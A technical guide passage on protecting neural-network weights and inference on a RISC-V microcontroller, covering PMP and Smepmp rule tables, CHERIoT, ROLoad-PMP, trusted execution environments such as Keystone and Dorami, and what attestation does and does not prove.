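A non-neural controller keeps part of the original function. It might slow a car using radar distance and fixed rules, or make a satellite instrument store its pictures for people on the ground to sort. It needs no weights, so it also works when the model has a valid signature but has proved unreliable. It is the most expensive of the three options because engineers have to design and test a second way of doing the job, often with a different sensor. Its code also needs a signature.

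For a car, it makes sense to combine two slots with a non-neural controller that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop. A satellite needs two slots plus the minimal fallback, and its operator also has to deal with flipped bits. It is better to repair the weights and then apply the strict check, because a check that tolerated a few wrong bits could also accept an attacker's changes. Error-correcting codes will fix most single flips before the hash is computed. For the rest, the list of 64 block digests shows which 4 KiB block is damaged, and the firmware can replace it from the second copy. This works even if both copies have errors, as long as no block is damaged in both. If one is, the ground station has to send only that block instead of the whole model.

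## Dividing memory with physical memory protection

Secure boot checks that the code and weights are genuine when the controller starts, but it does not stop one running task from reading or changing another's memory. On the example controller, the communications and inference tasks both run in user mode, so PMP has to keep each out of the other's memory. Firmware in machine mode writes a list of memory rules, and the core checks every instruction fetch, load and store in user mode against that list.

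The number of PMP entries varies by chip. According to lowRISC's *Physical Memory Protection (PMP)*, Ibex leaves PMP out by default. A chip designer who enables it gets four entries unless they configure a different number, up to 16.

### What a PMP entry contains

Each entry consists of an address register and a configuration byte. RISC-V International's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13* defines the fields of the byte:

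| Bits | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | Allows reading |
| 1 | W | Allows writing; basic PMP reserves W without R |
| 2 | X | Allows execution |
| 4–3 | A | Address mode: 00 off, 01 TOR, 10 NA4, 11 NAPOT |
| 6–5 | – | Reserved |
| 7 | L | Locks the entry |

Setting an entry's lock bit makes the core ignore further writes to that entry until the next reset. It also makes the entry's R, W and X bits apply to machine mode, which they otherwise don't restrict.

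The address register leaves out the lowest two bits of an address, so firmware shifts the address right by two bits before storing it. The address mode determines how the core interprets the stored value.

NAPOT stands for "naturally aligned power of two". The region's size must be a power of two and at least 8 bytes, and its start address must be a multiple of its size. The lowest bits of such an address are always zero, so PMP can use them to record the size as a row of ones:

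address register = (start >> 2) | (size ÷ 8 − 1)

Here ">> 2" is the shift and "|" combines the bits of the two numbers. For the weights, which start at 0x20040000 and occupy 0x40000 bytes:

- 0x20040000 >> 2 = 0x08010000
- 0x40000 ÷ 8 − 1 = 0x7FFF
- combined: 0x08017FFF

The value ends in 15 ones, which the core reads as a size of 2¹⁵⁺³ = 262,144 bytes. A locked, read-only rule for this region has L = 1, A = 11 and R = 1, with the other bits zero. That gives 10011001 in binary, or 0x99.

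An NA4 entry covers exactly four bytes, enough for one device register. Some chips do not support NA4. The OpenHW Foundation documents a minimum region of 8 bytes for its CVA6 core, and Ibex treats NA4 entries as off if the designer chose a larger minimum. If the missing rule should have granted access, the resulting fault will alert developers, but if it should have blocked one register inside a larger permitted region, that register stays open without any warning.

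In TOR ("top of range") mode, an entry's region runs from the address in the preceding entry's register up to, but not including, the address in its own. If entry 0 uses TOR, its region starts at address zero. TOR can fit any region whose ends are multiples of the chip's minimum size. The network's 250,000 weights end 12,144 bytes before the end of their region, and a TOR rule could leave out those spare bytes with 0x08010000 in one address register and 0x0801F424 in the next. This would take two entries instead of the one NAPOT needs.

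### Which entry decides

Several entries may cover the same address. The lowest-numbered entry that matches any byte of an access decides the result, and it must cover every byte of the access. If it covers only the second half of an 8-byte load, the load fails, even if a later entry would have allowed all of it.

If no entry matches an access, only machine mode may make it. The specification applies this restriction to any chip that has PMP entries, even if they are all switched off, so a user program faults on its first instruction if the firmware has not set any rules. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (Riedel, van der Maas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the restriction as taking effect once at least one entry is configured.

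### A complete table for the two tasks

The table below lists seven rules for the example controller. When the firmware switches tasks, it changes the configuration bytes but not the address registers.

| Entry | Region | Start | Size | Address register | During inference | During communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weights | 0x20040000 | 256 KiB | 0x08017FFF | 0x19: read | 0x18: none |
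| 1 | Inference code | 0x20020000 | 64 KiB | 0x08009FFF | 0x1D: read, execute | 0x18: none |
| 2 | Communications code | 0x20030000 | 64 KiB | 0x0800DFFF | 0x18: none | 0x1D: read, execute |
| 3 | Input picture | 0x80010000 | 32 KiB | 0x20004FFF | 0x19: read | 0x18: none |
| 4 | Arena and inference stack | 0x80040000 | 256 KiB | 0x20017FFF | 0x1B: read, write | 0x18: none |
| 5 | Communications data | 0x80020000 | 128 KiB | 0x2000BFFF | 0x18: none | 0x1B: read, write |
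| 6 | Results | 0x80018000 | 4 KiB | 0x200061FF | 0x1B: read, write | 0x19: read |

The input picture has its own buffer outside the arena, so the camera driver never needs access to the activations. The firmware occupies the first 128 KiB of flash and the first 64 KiB of SRAM. Those areas need no rules here, because user mode has no access by default.

The same default blocks both tasks from accessing device registers, including those of the DMA engine. This matters because protection inside the core does not cover accesses that a DMA engine or accelerator makes on its own, as Cunha, Martins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconfiguring System-Level Protection Through Bounded Delegation in RISC-V MCUs*.

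On a 32-bit chip, each configuration register holds the bytes for four entries, with the lowest-numbered entry in the lowest byte. Switching tasks therefore takes two register writes:

| Register | During inference | During communications |
|---|---|---|
| pmpcfg0 | 0x19181D19 | 0x181D1818 |
| pmpcfg1 | 0x001B181B | 0x00191B18 |

A single flipped bit, whether from radiation or a deliberate fault, could turn 0x18 into 0x19 and let the communications task read the weights.

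Three accesses show how the rules work:

1. The inference task loads a weight from 0x20041234. Entry 0 matches and allows reading, so the load succeeds.
2. An attacker takes over the communications task through a bug in its parser and tries to load the same address. Entry 0 matches again, but its byte is now 0x18, so the core raises a load access fault. The firmware can then restart the task.
3. The hijacked task asks the firmware to copy the next message to 0x80050000, an address in the arena. The firmware fails to check the address and makes the copy in machine mode. Entry 4 matches with 0x18, but the entry is unlocked, so machine mode ignores its permissions. The write succeeds, and the attacker has changed the activations.

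### What basic PMP leaves open in machine mode

The third access shows the main weakness of basic PMP. Machine mode can read, write and execute anything in a region unless a locked rule covers it. An attacker who controls a user task may therefore trick the firmware into using memory on the attacker's behalf. According to RISC-V International's *"Smepmp" Extension for PMP Enhancements for memory access and execution prevention*, the danger is greatest on chips with only machine and user modes, because the whole operating system then runs in machine mode. The example controller has only these two modes.

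Locking the rules does not solve the problem, because a locked rule gives every mode and every task the same permissions. With 0x99 in entry 0, the firmware could no longer write to the weights region, but the communications task could read it, and the firmware could not withdraw that permission when it switched tasks. An unlocked "no access" rule in front of the locked one would keep the communications task out. But it would also override the locked rule in machine mode, where the permissions of unlocked rules are not enforced, so the firmware could write to the weights again.

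With basic PMP, the owner must therefore choose between hiding the weights from the communications task and protecting them from firmware bugs. The settings in the table hide the weights, because the flash controller may be able to block writes separately.

Locked rules work well when every mode should have the same limits. *LIRA-V* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and Jaloyan, 2021) uses one to hide a signing key on a small microcontroller with eight PMP entries. The key is built into the instructions of the signing routine, and that region is execute-only, so even machine-mode code can run the routine but not read it. But PMP does not control where a program enters a region, so an attacker who jumped into the middle of the routine might still learn something about the key. *LIRA-V* assumes that the measuring procedure runs without interruption and points to small hardware additions that can enforce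 this.

Firmware can also prevent the third access without new hardware. A setting named MPRV makes machine-mode loads and stores use the permissions of a less privileged mode. If the firmware turns it on while copying the message, the core applies the communications task's rules and the write to the arena fails. But the programmer has to remember to turn it on everywhere the firmware uses an address from a task.

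### How Smepmp restricts machine mode

Smepmp adds a control register, mseccfg, with three settings:

- Machine-mode lockdown (MML) gives each rule to machine mode, to the less privileged modes, or to both. Machine mode can then execute code only where a rule allows it.
- Machine-mode allowlist policy (MMWP) denies machine mode any access that no rule covers.
- Rule locking bypass (RLB) lets firmware edit locked rules during start-up. RISC-V International warns that leaving it on afterwards makes the locks worthless.

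The first two settings stay on until reset. Lockdown also changes the meaning of the lock bit. A rule with L set now normally belongs to machine mode alone, and a rule with L clear normally belongs to user and supervisor modes. Combinations that basic PMP reserves or uses for something else now describe shared regions. The same byte can therefore have a different effect:

| Byte | L, R, W, X | Basic PMP: machine mode | Basic PMP: user mode | Lockdown: machine mode | Lockdown: user mode |
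|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x99 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Read | Read | Read | None |
| 0x19 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Everything | Read | None | Read |
| 0x18 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Everything | None | None | None |
| 0x1A | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Reserved | Reserved | Read, write | Read |
| 0x9F | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Everything | Everything | Read | Read |

If a developer uses 0x99 for the weights and later turns on lockdown, the signature check at start-up still passes because the firmware can read the weights. However, the inference task faults the first time it loads a weight. If only the inference task needs the weights, the correct byte is 0x19. The byte 0x9F gives both modes locked read access, but it also lets the communications task read the weights. 0x9F is dangerous with lockdown off because it lets all software read, write and execute the region until the next reset.

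With lockdown on, only one existing byte in the table for the two tasks has to change. The camera driver runs in machine mode and must write the picture that the inference task reads, so entry 3 becomes 0x1A during inference. The firmware also needs locked rules for its own code (0x9D), its data (0x9B) and the device registers (0x9B). RISC-V International advises placing locked rules before unlocked ones, so these three go at the front of the table, which grows to ten entries.

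At start-up, the firmware has to write the rule for its own code before it turns on lockdown, because lockdown blocks new executable rules for machine mode. If the rule is missing, the firmware cannot fetch its next instruction and the controller hangs. The firmware should write 0x1A after it turns on lockdown, because basic PMP reserves that combination of bits.

The third access now fails even if the programmer forgets MPRV, because 0x18 blocks machine mode too. A request to copy the message into the firmware's own data would still succeed, so the firmware should check addresses anyway. Smepmp is also designed for machine-mode software that has bugs but is not controlled by an attacker, who could rewrite the unlocked rules.

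The same restriction is useful in larger systems. Under basic PMP, a security monitor can always reach enclave memory. *Dorami* (2024) describes how Smepmp can confine the monitor to its own region.

A product whose data sheet lists Smepmp may not use it. Ibex, for example, includes the extension whenever it includes PMP, but the extension behaves exactly like basic PMP until mseccfg is set.

### Common mistakes and how they show

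| Mistake | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry order | A rule for reading all of flash comes before the weights rule | No fault; the communications task can read the weights |
| Unprotected lower bound in TOR mode | Firmware reuses the preceding address register for another rule | The region grows downwards without a fault, shrinks, or disappears |
| Too few entries | Firmware written for 16 entries runs on a chip with four | The missing registers read as zero, and tasks fault where a rule is missing |
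| Region rounded up to a power of two | A 160 KiB buffer gets a 256 KiB rule | No fault; the task can reach the next 96 KiB |
| Writable code | All of SRAM gets 0x1F, which allows everything | No fault; an attacker's injected code runs |
| Rules left from the previous task | Entry 4 keeps 0x1B after the switch to communications | No fault; the communications task can change activations |

Most of these mistakes give too much access, so the product passes its ordinary tests. Developers also need to test that forbidden accesses fail. Each task should try to read the other's memory just after a switch, write to its own code, and execute its own data. If any of these attempts succeeds, a rule is wrong.

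When two neighbouring TOR regions share a boundary register, shrinking the operating system's region may enlarge the user's region by the same amount (Du and Yang, 2026). This mistake affects unlocked rules, because locking a TOR entry also freezes the address register that holds its lower bound. *RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)* (Du and Yang, 2026) defines a version of PMP that an operating system in supervisor mode can control. RISC-V International ratified the document in August 2026.

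Du and Yang recommend using only TOR, with a separate pair of entries for each region. This prevents shared boundaries and wastes no memory on rounding. But with lockdown on, the example controller has ten regions, which would need 20 entries, and the chip has only 16. NAPOT suits this controller better, as long as the developers arrange memory in aligned powers of two from the start.

Firmware often uses some of the entries itself. On the 16-entry processor used in *ROLoad-PMP* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024), OpenSBI, a common machine-mode firmware, left 11 for everything else. When entries run short, developers may merge neighbouring regions, which can expose one task's data to another.

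Even carefully written systems can contain rounding errors. Tock, an operating system for microcontrollers, checks that each NAPOT region has a valid size and alignment before using it. While formally verifying Tock, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (2025, *TickTock*) still found a rounding bug in its code for Arm chips, whose memory protection works in fixed steps. Suppose a program needs 7,000 bytes, the kernel's private data for that program starts immediately afterwards, and the step is 512 bytes. The hardware must open 14 steps, or 7,168 bytes, so the program can access 168 bytes of kernel data. Tock checked for such overlaps but missed some cases. PMP allows more flexible regions than those Arm chips, but a NAPOT rule for a badly sized buffer creates the same problem.

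Rindisbacher and colleagues also found that Tock's Arm code could start a program without leaving privileged mode, which let the program bypass memory protection altogether. Protecting memory therefore requires both a correct table and correct code for switching tasks.

To avoid leaving old rules active, Du and Yang recommend switching off the outgoing task's entries, writing the new addresses and permissions, and only then switching on the new entries. Interrupts should stay off throughout. Larger processors with virtual memory may cache old PMP results, so the firmware must run an SFENCE.VMA instruction after changing the rules. The example controller has no virtual memory, so it does not need this step.

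### Permissions for each pointer with CHERI

PMP separates tasks but does not protect a task from its own bugs. Suppose the communications task reserves 64 bytes for a device name and receives a message containing an 80-byte name. A parser that does not check the length writes the last 16 bytes over whatever comes next in memory, perhaps the address of a function. PMP allows this because all 80 bytes lie within the task's own data region.

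CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, would stop the write at the 65th byte. It replaces each pointer, a stored memory address, with a capability. A capability contains the address, the lower and upper limits of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as read or write. Software can narrow these limits but not widen them. A hidden tag bit marks the capability as valid. The hardware clears the tag if a program overwrites part of the capability with ordinary data, so an attacker cannot turn a number from a message into a working pointer.

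CHERIoT is a version of CHERI for small RISC-V controllers. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its operating system, which isolates memory using only capabilities. The hardware also stops programs from using memory after they have freed it. A capability can prevent its receiver from changing the data it points to or anything reachable from that data. The inference task could use such a capability to share its results without a separate 4 KiB region.

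Amar and colleagues ran an internet-connected application with 13 isolated compartments in 243 KB of memory. The developers fully isolated its existing network code, about 25,000 lines, by adding 1,700 lines around it without changing the original source. A memory bug still interrupts the affected compartment. When the researchers deliberately crashed the network code, it restarted in 0.27 seconds, but the application took another 12 seconds to reconnect.

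Riedel and colleagues at lowRISC compared the chip area that PMP and CHERIoT need on Ibex. They measured area in thousands of gate equivalents (kGE), where one gate equivalent is the area of a simple logic gate, and then estimated the effect on a complete OpenTitan Earl Grey chip.

| Design | Core area | Increase in the core | Estimated increase in the whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex without memory protection | 57 kGE | – | – |
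| Ibex with 16 PMP entries and Smepmp | 81 kGE | 42% | 0.6% |
| Ibex with CHERIoT | 90 kGE | 57% | 1% |

The percentages for the whole chip are small because the unprotected core takes up only about 1.4 per cent of it, while memory and cryptographic hardware occupy much of the rest. They would be larger for the same core on a simpler chip. The CHERIoT figure includes 0.2 percentage points for the wider SRAM needed to store the tags.

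CHERIoT also slows the processor, an effect the area study did not measure. Amar and colleagues report a loss of 20.65 per cent on CoreMark, a general processor benchmark, compared with a similar core without CHERI. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from a narrow memory connection that needs two reads to load one capability. Neural networks spend most of their time loading numbers rather than pointers, so they may slow down less.

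An owner who is still choosing a core and has a lot of C code that handles external messages should seriously consider CHERIoT. On an existing chip without hardware capabilities, PMP with Smepmp is the practical choice, because firmware cannot add them.

### Checking where data comes from with ROLoad-PMP

ROLoad-PMP, by Tan and colleagues, keeps PMP and makes a smaller hardware change. It gives each PMP region a numeric key and adds load instructions that work only if the region they read from is read-only and has the expected key. A modified compiler puts the addresses of permitted functions in such regions, grouped by function type. If an attacker overwrites a function pointer with the address of injected data, the new load instruction faults before the program can jump there.

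The same check could protect a pointer to the weights. Signing the weights in flash does not help if an attacker can change the pointer in SRAM and make the inference code read false weights from elsewhere. A special load instruction would reject false weights stored in writable memory.

In a prototype on a programmable chip, the change added less than 1.4 per cent to the hardware. It slowed the Linux kernel benchmarks by less than 0.853 per cent on average, compared with up to 2.48 per cent for a software method with a similar purpose. The prototype used a larger 64-bit core, so the figures may differ on a microcontroller.

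An attacker can still replace one permitted value with another that has the same key. The method also works only for values known at compile time. It uses PMP entries, and the example controller already uses ten, leaving only six for additional keyed regions.

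## Running inference in a trusted execution environment

PMP rules can keep the communications task from accessing the weights, but they don't let anyone outside the controller verify what code is running in the memory they protect. They are also only as reliable as the firmware that rewrites them. A TEE assigns both verification and rule changes to a security monitor, a small machine-mode program that creates enclaves, changes the PMP rules when execution passes between them, and signs statements about the enclaves' contents.

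*Keystone* (2020), by Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, presents the best-known open-source TEE for RISC-V. A Keystone enclave consists of a runtime in supervisor mode, which manages the enclave's memory, and an application in user mode. The ordinary operating system stays outside the enclave, and Keystone treats it as hostile. Keystone requires no changes to the processor core, but the chip must have PMP, a source of random numbers, and a secret device key that only the boot code can read.

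### One inference call from request to result

Before the first call, the operating system finds a free block of memory, copies the enclave into it and asks the monitor to take over. The monitor checks that the block does not overlap its own memory or another enclave. It then adds a PMP entry that closes the block to all other software, and hashes the contents. After that, each inference follows the same path:

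| Step | What happens | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | An application puts a picture in a buffer it shares with the enclave, and the operating system calls the monitor | The camera driver, for a genuine picture; the operating system, for making the call at all |
| 2. Entry | The core enters machine mode at a fixed address; the monitor checks the request and saves the caller's registers | The core, the monitor and all other machine-mode firmware |
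| 3. PMP change | The monitor opens the enclave's memory and closes the operating system's, except for the shared buffer | The PMP hardware and the same firmware |
| 4. Run | The monitor sets a timer and starts the enclave, which copies the picture into private memory and runs the network | The runtime, the inference code and the weights |
| 5. Return | The enclave writes the label to the shared buffer and calls the monitor | The inference code, which must write nothing else there |
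| 6. Clearing | The monitor stores the enclave's registers in its own memory, restores the caller's and reverses the PMP change | The monitor and all other machine-mode firmware |
| 7. Use | The application reads the label | The application and the operating system, which can both alter it |

The enclave has to copy the picture before checking it. Otherwise a program on another core, or a DMA engine, could change the picture between the check and the inference.

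In step 6, the monitor has to clear every register that could hold weights or activations, including vector registers, which can hold many of them at once. A monitor written for a standard core may miss registers that a custom neural-network extension adds, so a developer who ports the monitor should check for these.

The monitor erases the activations when the operating system destroys the enclave rather than after each call, because PMP prevents other software from accessing them while the enclave exists. The picture and label stay in the shared buffer until something overwrites them, so the application should erase them if they are private.

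When an enclave uses an operating system service, such as reading a file, it has to check the result. A hostile operating system could return a false length or address that makes the enclave overwrite its own memory. Lee and colleagues leave these checks to the runtime and the application, and assume that both, along with the monitor, are free of bugs. They also exclude attacks on components inside the chip package from Keystone's threat model, and fault injection has since defeated Keystone's isolation.

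### Splitting the monitor from the other firmware

Any code in machine mode can normally write the PMP registers, so a bug in a machine-mode timer driver can expose every enclave even if the monitor has no bugs. In the first version of Keystone, machine mode contained 10,700 lines of code, of which the basic monitor made up 1,600. Most of the rest was a cryptographic library and existing code for start-up and exceptions.

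Firmware has grown since then. *Dorami* counts 23,942 lines in a 2023 version of OpenSBI, which includes modules from eight vendors. The OpenSBI mailing list contains fixes for buffer overflows, missing checks and similar bugs.

Smepmp alone does not separate the monitor from the firmware, because its rules apply to all of machine mode. Dorami adds the separation in software. At start-up, the boot loader searches the firmware for instructions that could change the PMP registers or the address of the exception handler. It checks every two bytes, because a RISC-V instruction can start at any even address. PMP rules then make the firmware's code unwritable and its data non-executable, so an attacker cannot add the forbidden instructions later. Calls and interrupts from the operating system go first to the monitor, which blocks access to its own memory and allows access to the firmware's before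 passing them on.

Returning to the monitor is harder, because the firmware must change the PMP rules to do so. Dorami permits only one instruction that changes them, at the very end of the firmware's code, which writes the constant zero to pmpcfg0. This removes the firmware's access to its own memory. The core then continues at the next address, which belongs to the monitor. An attacker who jumps to this instruction can only return control to the monitor.

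| Measurement | Keystone with Dorami, compared with Keystone alone |
|---|---|
| Trusted machine-mode code | 10,657 lines instead of 31,751 |
| Running an enclave | 0.12% slower |
| Switching into an enclave | 18.3% slower |
| Creating an enclave | 15.58% slower |
| Deleting an enclave | 17.17% slower |
| Handling a timer interrupt | 142% slower |
| Calling the firmware from the operating system | 290% slower |

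Long computations such as inference lose almost no speed, while programs that switch often lose more. A web server in an enclave handled 13 per cent fewer requests per second for small files. The test board had neither Smepmp nor the nine PMP entries that Dorami needs, so the researchers imitated the overhead with an extra register write. The figures are therefore estimates for a chip that has both.

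Dorami also needs rule locking bypass to stay on, which RISC-V International advises against. With lockdown on, machine-mode rules carry the lock bit, and the monitor can switch them only if the bypass is on. Dorami then has to rely on the search for forbidden instructions, instead of the locks, to protect the rules. The layout would also need changes for the example controller, because pmpcfg0 holds eight entries on a 64-bit core but only four on a 32-bit one. On a controller this small, it is simpler to move drivers out of machine mode and keep the remaining firmware short enough to review.

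### Choosing a design for the processor

Keystone suits processors that run Linux. The example controller has no supervisor mode, so it needs a design that uses only machine and user modes, such as MultiZone, a commercial product from Hex Five Security. MultiZone runs a small kernel in machine mode and several programs in separate user-mode zones, which are isolated by PMP rules. The example controller's two tasks are already separated in a similar way.

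Espressif's ESP-TEE, for the ESP32-C6 wireless microcontroller, runs trusted software in machine mode and the whole ordinary application in user mode, as Billore and Hase explain in *Trusted Execution Environment (TEE) on ESP32-C6*. PMP and Espressif's own access-control hardware separate the two, with settings that stay locked until reset. The trusted side handles secure storage, signing, attestation and its own updates. It is a poor place for a neural network, because a bug in the image-processing code would give an attacker machine-mode access.

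Other projects provide parts of a TEE or need unusual hardware. The European project VEDLIoT developed a PMP unit for the open-source VexRiscv core (Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues, *VEDLIoT*, 2022). A chip designer can build a TEE on this unit, but still needs a monitor and attestation software. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) describes TIMBER-V, which isolates programs on small processors using tagged memory, which standard cores lack.

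When trusted and untrusted software share a core, data can leak through the cache. In *HECTOR-V*, Nasahl, Schilling and colleagues avoid this by running trusted software on a small hardened processor on the same chip as the main one. A hardware security monitor controls which processor can use each peripheral. They chose a tiny core because typical secure services, such as processing passwords, are small. A neural network would probably run slowly on it.

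*Trusted Hart for Mobile RISC-V Security* (Ushakov, Sovio and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that reserves one of a phone processor's normal cores for security ("hart" is RISC-V's term for a hardware thread, usually a core). This core runs a trusted operating system based on the small seL4 kernel, while the other cores run Keystone enclaves. The trusted core can store secrets for as long as the device is on, whereas an enclave's memory is lost when the operating system destroys the enclave. Because the design needs a dedicated core, it cannot be used on a single-core controller.

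On larger processors, supervisor domains can isolate complete operating systems from one another. When software in supervisor mode requests a switch, the root domain manager saves the current domain's state, loads the other domain's identifier into a CSR and resumes execution in that domain. The Smmpt extension stores the memory access rules in tables instead of PMP registers, which allows many more regions. The Confidential VM Extension (CoVE) defines how an untrusted host and a protected virtual machine communicate with a security manager that runs in its own domain. Applications can run unmodified in such a virtual machine.

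| Design | What it isolates | Hardware it needs | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | Several enclaves, each with its own runtime | Machine, supervisor and user modes; PMP | Open source, used mainly in research |
| MultiZone | Several user-mode programs | Machine and user modes; PMP | Commercial product |
| ESP-TEE | One trusted side from one application | ESP32-C6 | Vendor software; beta release planned when Billore and Hase presented it |
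| HECTOR-V | Software on a separate secure core | Custom chip | Prototype on a programmable chip |
| Trusted Hart | A trusted operating system on its own core, plus enclaves | Several cores; PMP | Prototype on a development board |
| Supervisor domains | Complete operating systems | New CSRs; PMP or Smmpt | Draft specification |
| CoVE | Virtual machines | Hypervisor extension and supervisor domains | Draft specification |

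The Keystone Enclave website lists a 2020 prototype from the disk maker Seagate under industry users. An owner who uses Keystone in a product should therefore expect to do much of the hardening and maintenance.

RISC-V International has ratified the PMP and Smepmp specifications. In August 2025, it listed SPMP, supervisor domains, Smmpt and CoVE as stable but not yet ratified, and it ratified SPMP in August 2026. An early chip may differ from the final specification, so buyers should ask which version it follows.

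### How much of the network to isolate

An owner can put the whole network, only some of its layers, or only the keys in the enclave. The table shows these choices for the example controller, assuming that the network's last layer has 64 inputs and 10 outputs and that the attacker controls all software outside the enclave except the monitor and other machine-mode firmware.

| Inside the enclave | Memory to isolate | Switches per picture | What the attacker can read |
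|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 64 KiB of code, 256 KiB of weights, 256 KiB of SRAM | 2 | Pictures and labels that pass through shared memory, and timing |
| Last layer only | Under 1 KiB of weights, plus code and a small buffer | 2 | The above, all other weights, and the last layer's inputs |
| Keys only | Tens of KiB for the cryptographic code | None after start-up | Everything except the keys |

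Lee and colleagues measured the first option with nine image classifiers on a 1 GHz RISC-V board. Compared with running outside the enclave, the 12-layer LeNet was 3.12 per cent faster and the 910-layer DenseNet was 7.35 per cent slower, with the other seven in between. LeNet ran faster because Keystone loads the whole program before it starts, so the program isn't interrupted to fetch missing pages. Networks with more layers requested memory more often, and the enclave's runtime handled these requests more slowly than Linux did. A much smaller test, which trained and ran a network for the logical function XOR, took 0.36 per cent longer under Keystone.

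These networks used a general-purpose framework and a lot of memory. LeNet has only 62,000 weights but needed 2 MB, four times the example controller's SRAM, and DenseNet needed 570 MB. A network compiled with a fixed arena requests no memory while it runs, so most of the extra time should come from the two switches. At Keystone's 1,800 to 2,600 cycles each, these would take 36 to 52 microseconds at 100 MHz, or less than 0.2 per cent of the time between pictures at 30 frames a second. This is an estimate, as there appear to be no published measurements of enclave inference on a RISC-V microcontroller.

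An enclave can run much more slowly if it does not fit in on-chip memory and has to encrypt data that leaves the chip. Lee and colleagues ran general test programs with 1 MB of on-chip memory, and those that fitted ran at normal speed. Of those that did not fit, a large-number arithmetic program took 12 per cent longer and a sorting program took about 270 times as long. They encrypted the data in software, and dedicated hardware would reduce the slowdown.

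Running only some layers in the enclave saves memory, but it exposes the inputs and often the outputs of those layers. In the example, each output of the last layer is a weighted sum of 64 inputs plus a constant, which gives 65 unknowns. An attacker who sees the exact outputs for 65 sufficiently different sets of inputs can find all the unknowns by solving linear equations. Rounding makes this harder but does not prevent it, because the attacker can collect more examples. The attacker can also feed false activations to the protected layers. If protected and unprotected layers alternate, each protected group adds two more switches, one into the enclave and one out. Keystone supports split applications, but there appear to be no measurements of a split network on RISC-V.

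Keeping only the keys in the enclave protects a device's identity and any model that is still encrypted, but once the enclave has decrypted the weights into ordinary memory, a hijacked operating system can copy them. Inference should run at normal speed because it never calls the enclave, although no RISC-V study has measured this either. Billore and Hase report that the ESP32-C6 takes 778 cycles to enter the trusted side and 365 to leave. The total is about 7 microseconds at 160 MHz, which is negligible for a call made once at start-up.

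On the example controller, the whole network should run inside the enclave, because the network is small, the enclave can read the weights directly from flash, and leaving some layers outside would save little. The inference code should run in user mode, while the monitor keeps the keys. A larger product that cannot isolate its whole network should protect the keys and assume that an attacker who takes over the operating system will get the weights.

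### What attestation proves

LIRA-V shows how attestation works on a small RISC-V chip without a full TEE. The device that wants evidence is the verifier, and Shepherd and colleagues describe these steps:

1. At reset, code in ROM locks the execute-only PMP rule that hides the signing key.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. Code in ROM hashes a fixed range of memory, block by block, into one value.
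4. The signing routine signs this value together with the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hash with the one it expects.

The nonce prevents an infected device from replaying an old answer. Two devices can also use three messages to check each other and set up an encrypted connection. A camera controller and a brake controller in a car could do this before they exchange data.

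The exchange took 11 seconds when each device hashed 64 KB, and 31 seconds when each hashed 256 KB. Most of the 31 seconds went to hashing, which took about 13 seconds per device. At 200 cycles per byte, the rate used earlier for software SHA-256, the same chip would hash 256 KB in about 0.16 seconds, so the hashing could be much faster. Shepherd and colleagues did not try to optimise their code, and they suggest adding a hardware hash accelerator.

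LIRA-V stores the expected hashes in the other device's ROM, which is impractical because every model update changes the hash and nobody can update a ROM. A product should store only a public key in ROM and accept any hash that appears in a signed manifest.

Keystone attests an enclave in two stages. According to Ushakov and colleagues, the device's key signs the monitor's hash and public key. The monitor's key then signs the enclave's hash and up to 1 KB of data that the enclave supplies. A verifier can therefore check the chain from the device to the enclave.

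If this hash covers the weights and the inference code, a valid report proves that a device with the right key had exactly those bytes in memory when it measured them. It does not prove any of the following:

- **The model is good.** A model with a hidden flaw has a valid hash too.
- **The memory is still the same.** Keystone measures an enclave when it creates it. Malware that interrupts LIRA-V's measurement could move to a part of memory that the code has already hashed.
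- **A particular label came from the model.** Other software could have produced or changed it.
- **The picture was real.** The model may have classified a picture that an attacker supplied.
- **Nobody has tampered with the chip.** Someone who has extracted the signing key can sign any hash.

A model's owner may send the decryption key only after checking the enclave. The enclave's initial hash then covers the code but not the decrypted weights, so the enclave has to hash the weights itself and put the result in its 1 KB of attestation data. ESP-TEE's attestation token lists the digests of the boot loader, the trusted software and the application. If the weights are in a separate flash partition, the developer has to add their digest to the token.

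The enclave can link a label to the model by putting the model's hash, the picture's hash, the label and the nonce in the same data field. The verifier can then confirm that the attested code reported this label for this picture. Producing a Keystone report takes 0.7 to 1.6 million cycles, or 7 to 16 milliseconds at 100 MHz. That is acceptable for an occasional important decision, but at 30 frames a second it would use up to half the time available for each picture.

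### Meeting deadlines when the other software is hostile

The owner of a control system needs to know the longest time a switch can take. Lee and colleagues report averages, and Billore and Hase do not say whether their figures are averages or maximums. A switch may take much longer when the caches are empty or another core is using the memory. Neither system has a published worst-case time, so the owner has to measure it on the actual chip under heavy load and add a margin.

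Creating and destroying enclaves takes much longer than switching. Keystone needed 2 to 7 million cycles to check and hash each 4 KiB memory page. At that rate, the 64 pages of weights on the example controller would take 1.3 to 4.5 seconds. Erasing the 256 KiB arena would take 3 to 7 milliseconds. The controller should therefore create the enclave once at start-up and reuse it for every picture.

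Some servers start a new enclave for each request. Umezawa, Saiki and Kimura (*Enclave Application Cache for RISC-V Keystone*, 2025) found that enclave start-up took over 85 per cent of the run time of a small signing program. They kept a copy of the measured enclave in protected memory and reused its hash, which made the program 6 to 40 times faster. The copy needs as much memory as the enclave, so this is of little use on a microcontroller.

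Interrupts also have to work during inference. If the enclave disabled them for a 20-millisecond run, a motor controller could miss many deadlines. In Keystone, machine-level interrupts go to the monitor, which can pause the enclave and return to the operating system. Each pause takes two switches. At 1,000 interrupts a second, the switches alone would use 3.6 to 5.2 per cent of a 100 MHz core.

ESP-TEE has separate interrupt handler tables for trusted and ordinary code. An interrupt belonging to either can arrive while either is running, which gives four cases to test. The case most likely to cause trouble is an ordinary interrupt that arrives while trusted code is running, because the chip has to protect the trusted code's registers before the ordinary handler starts.

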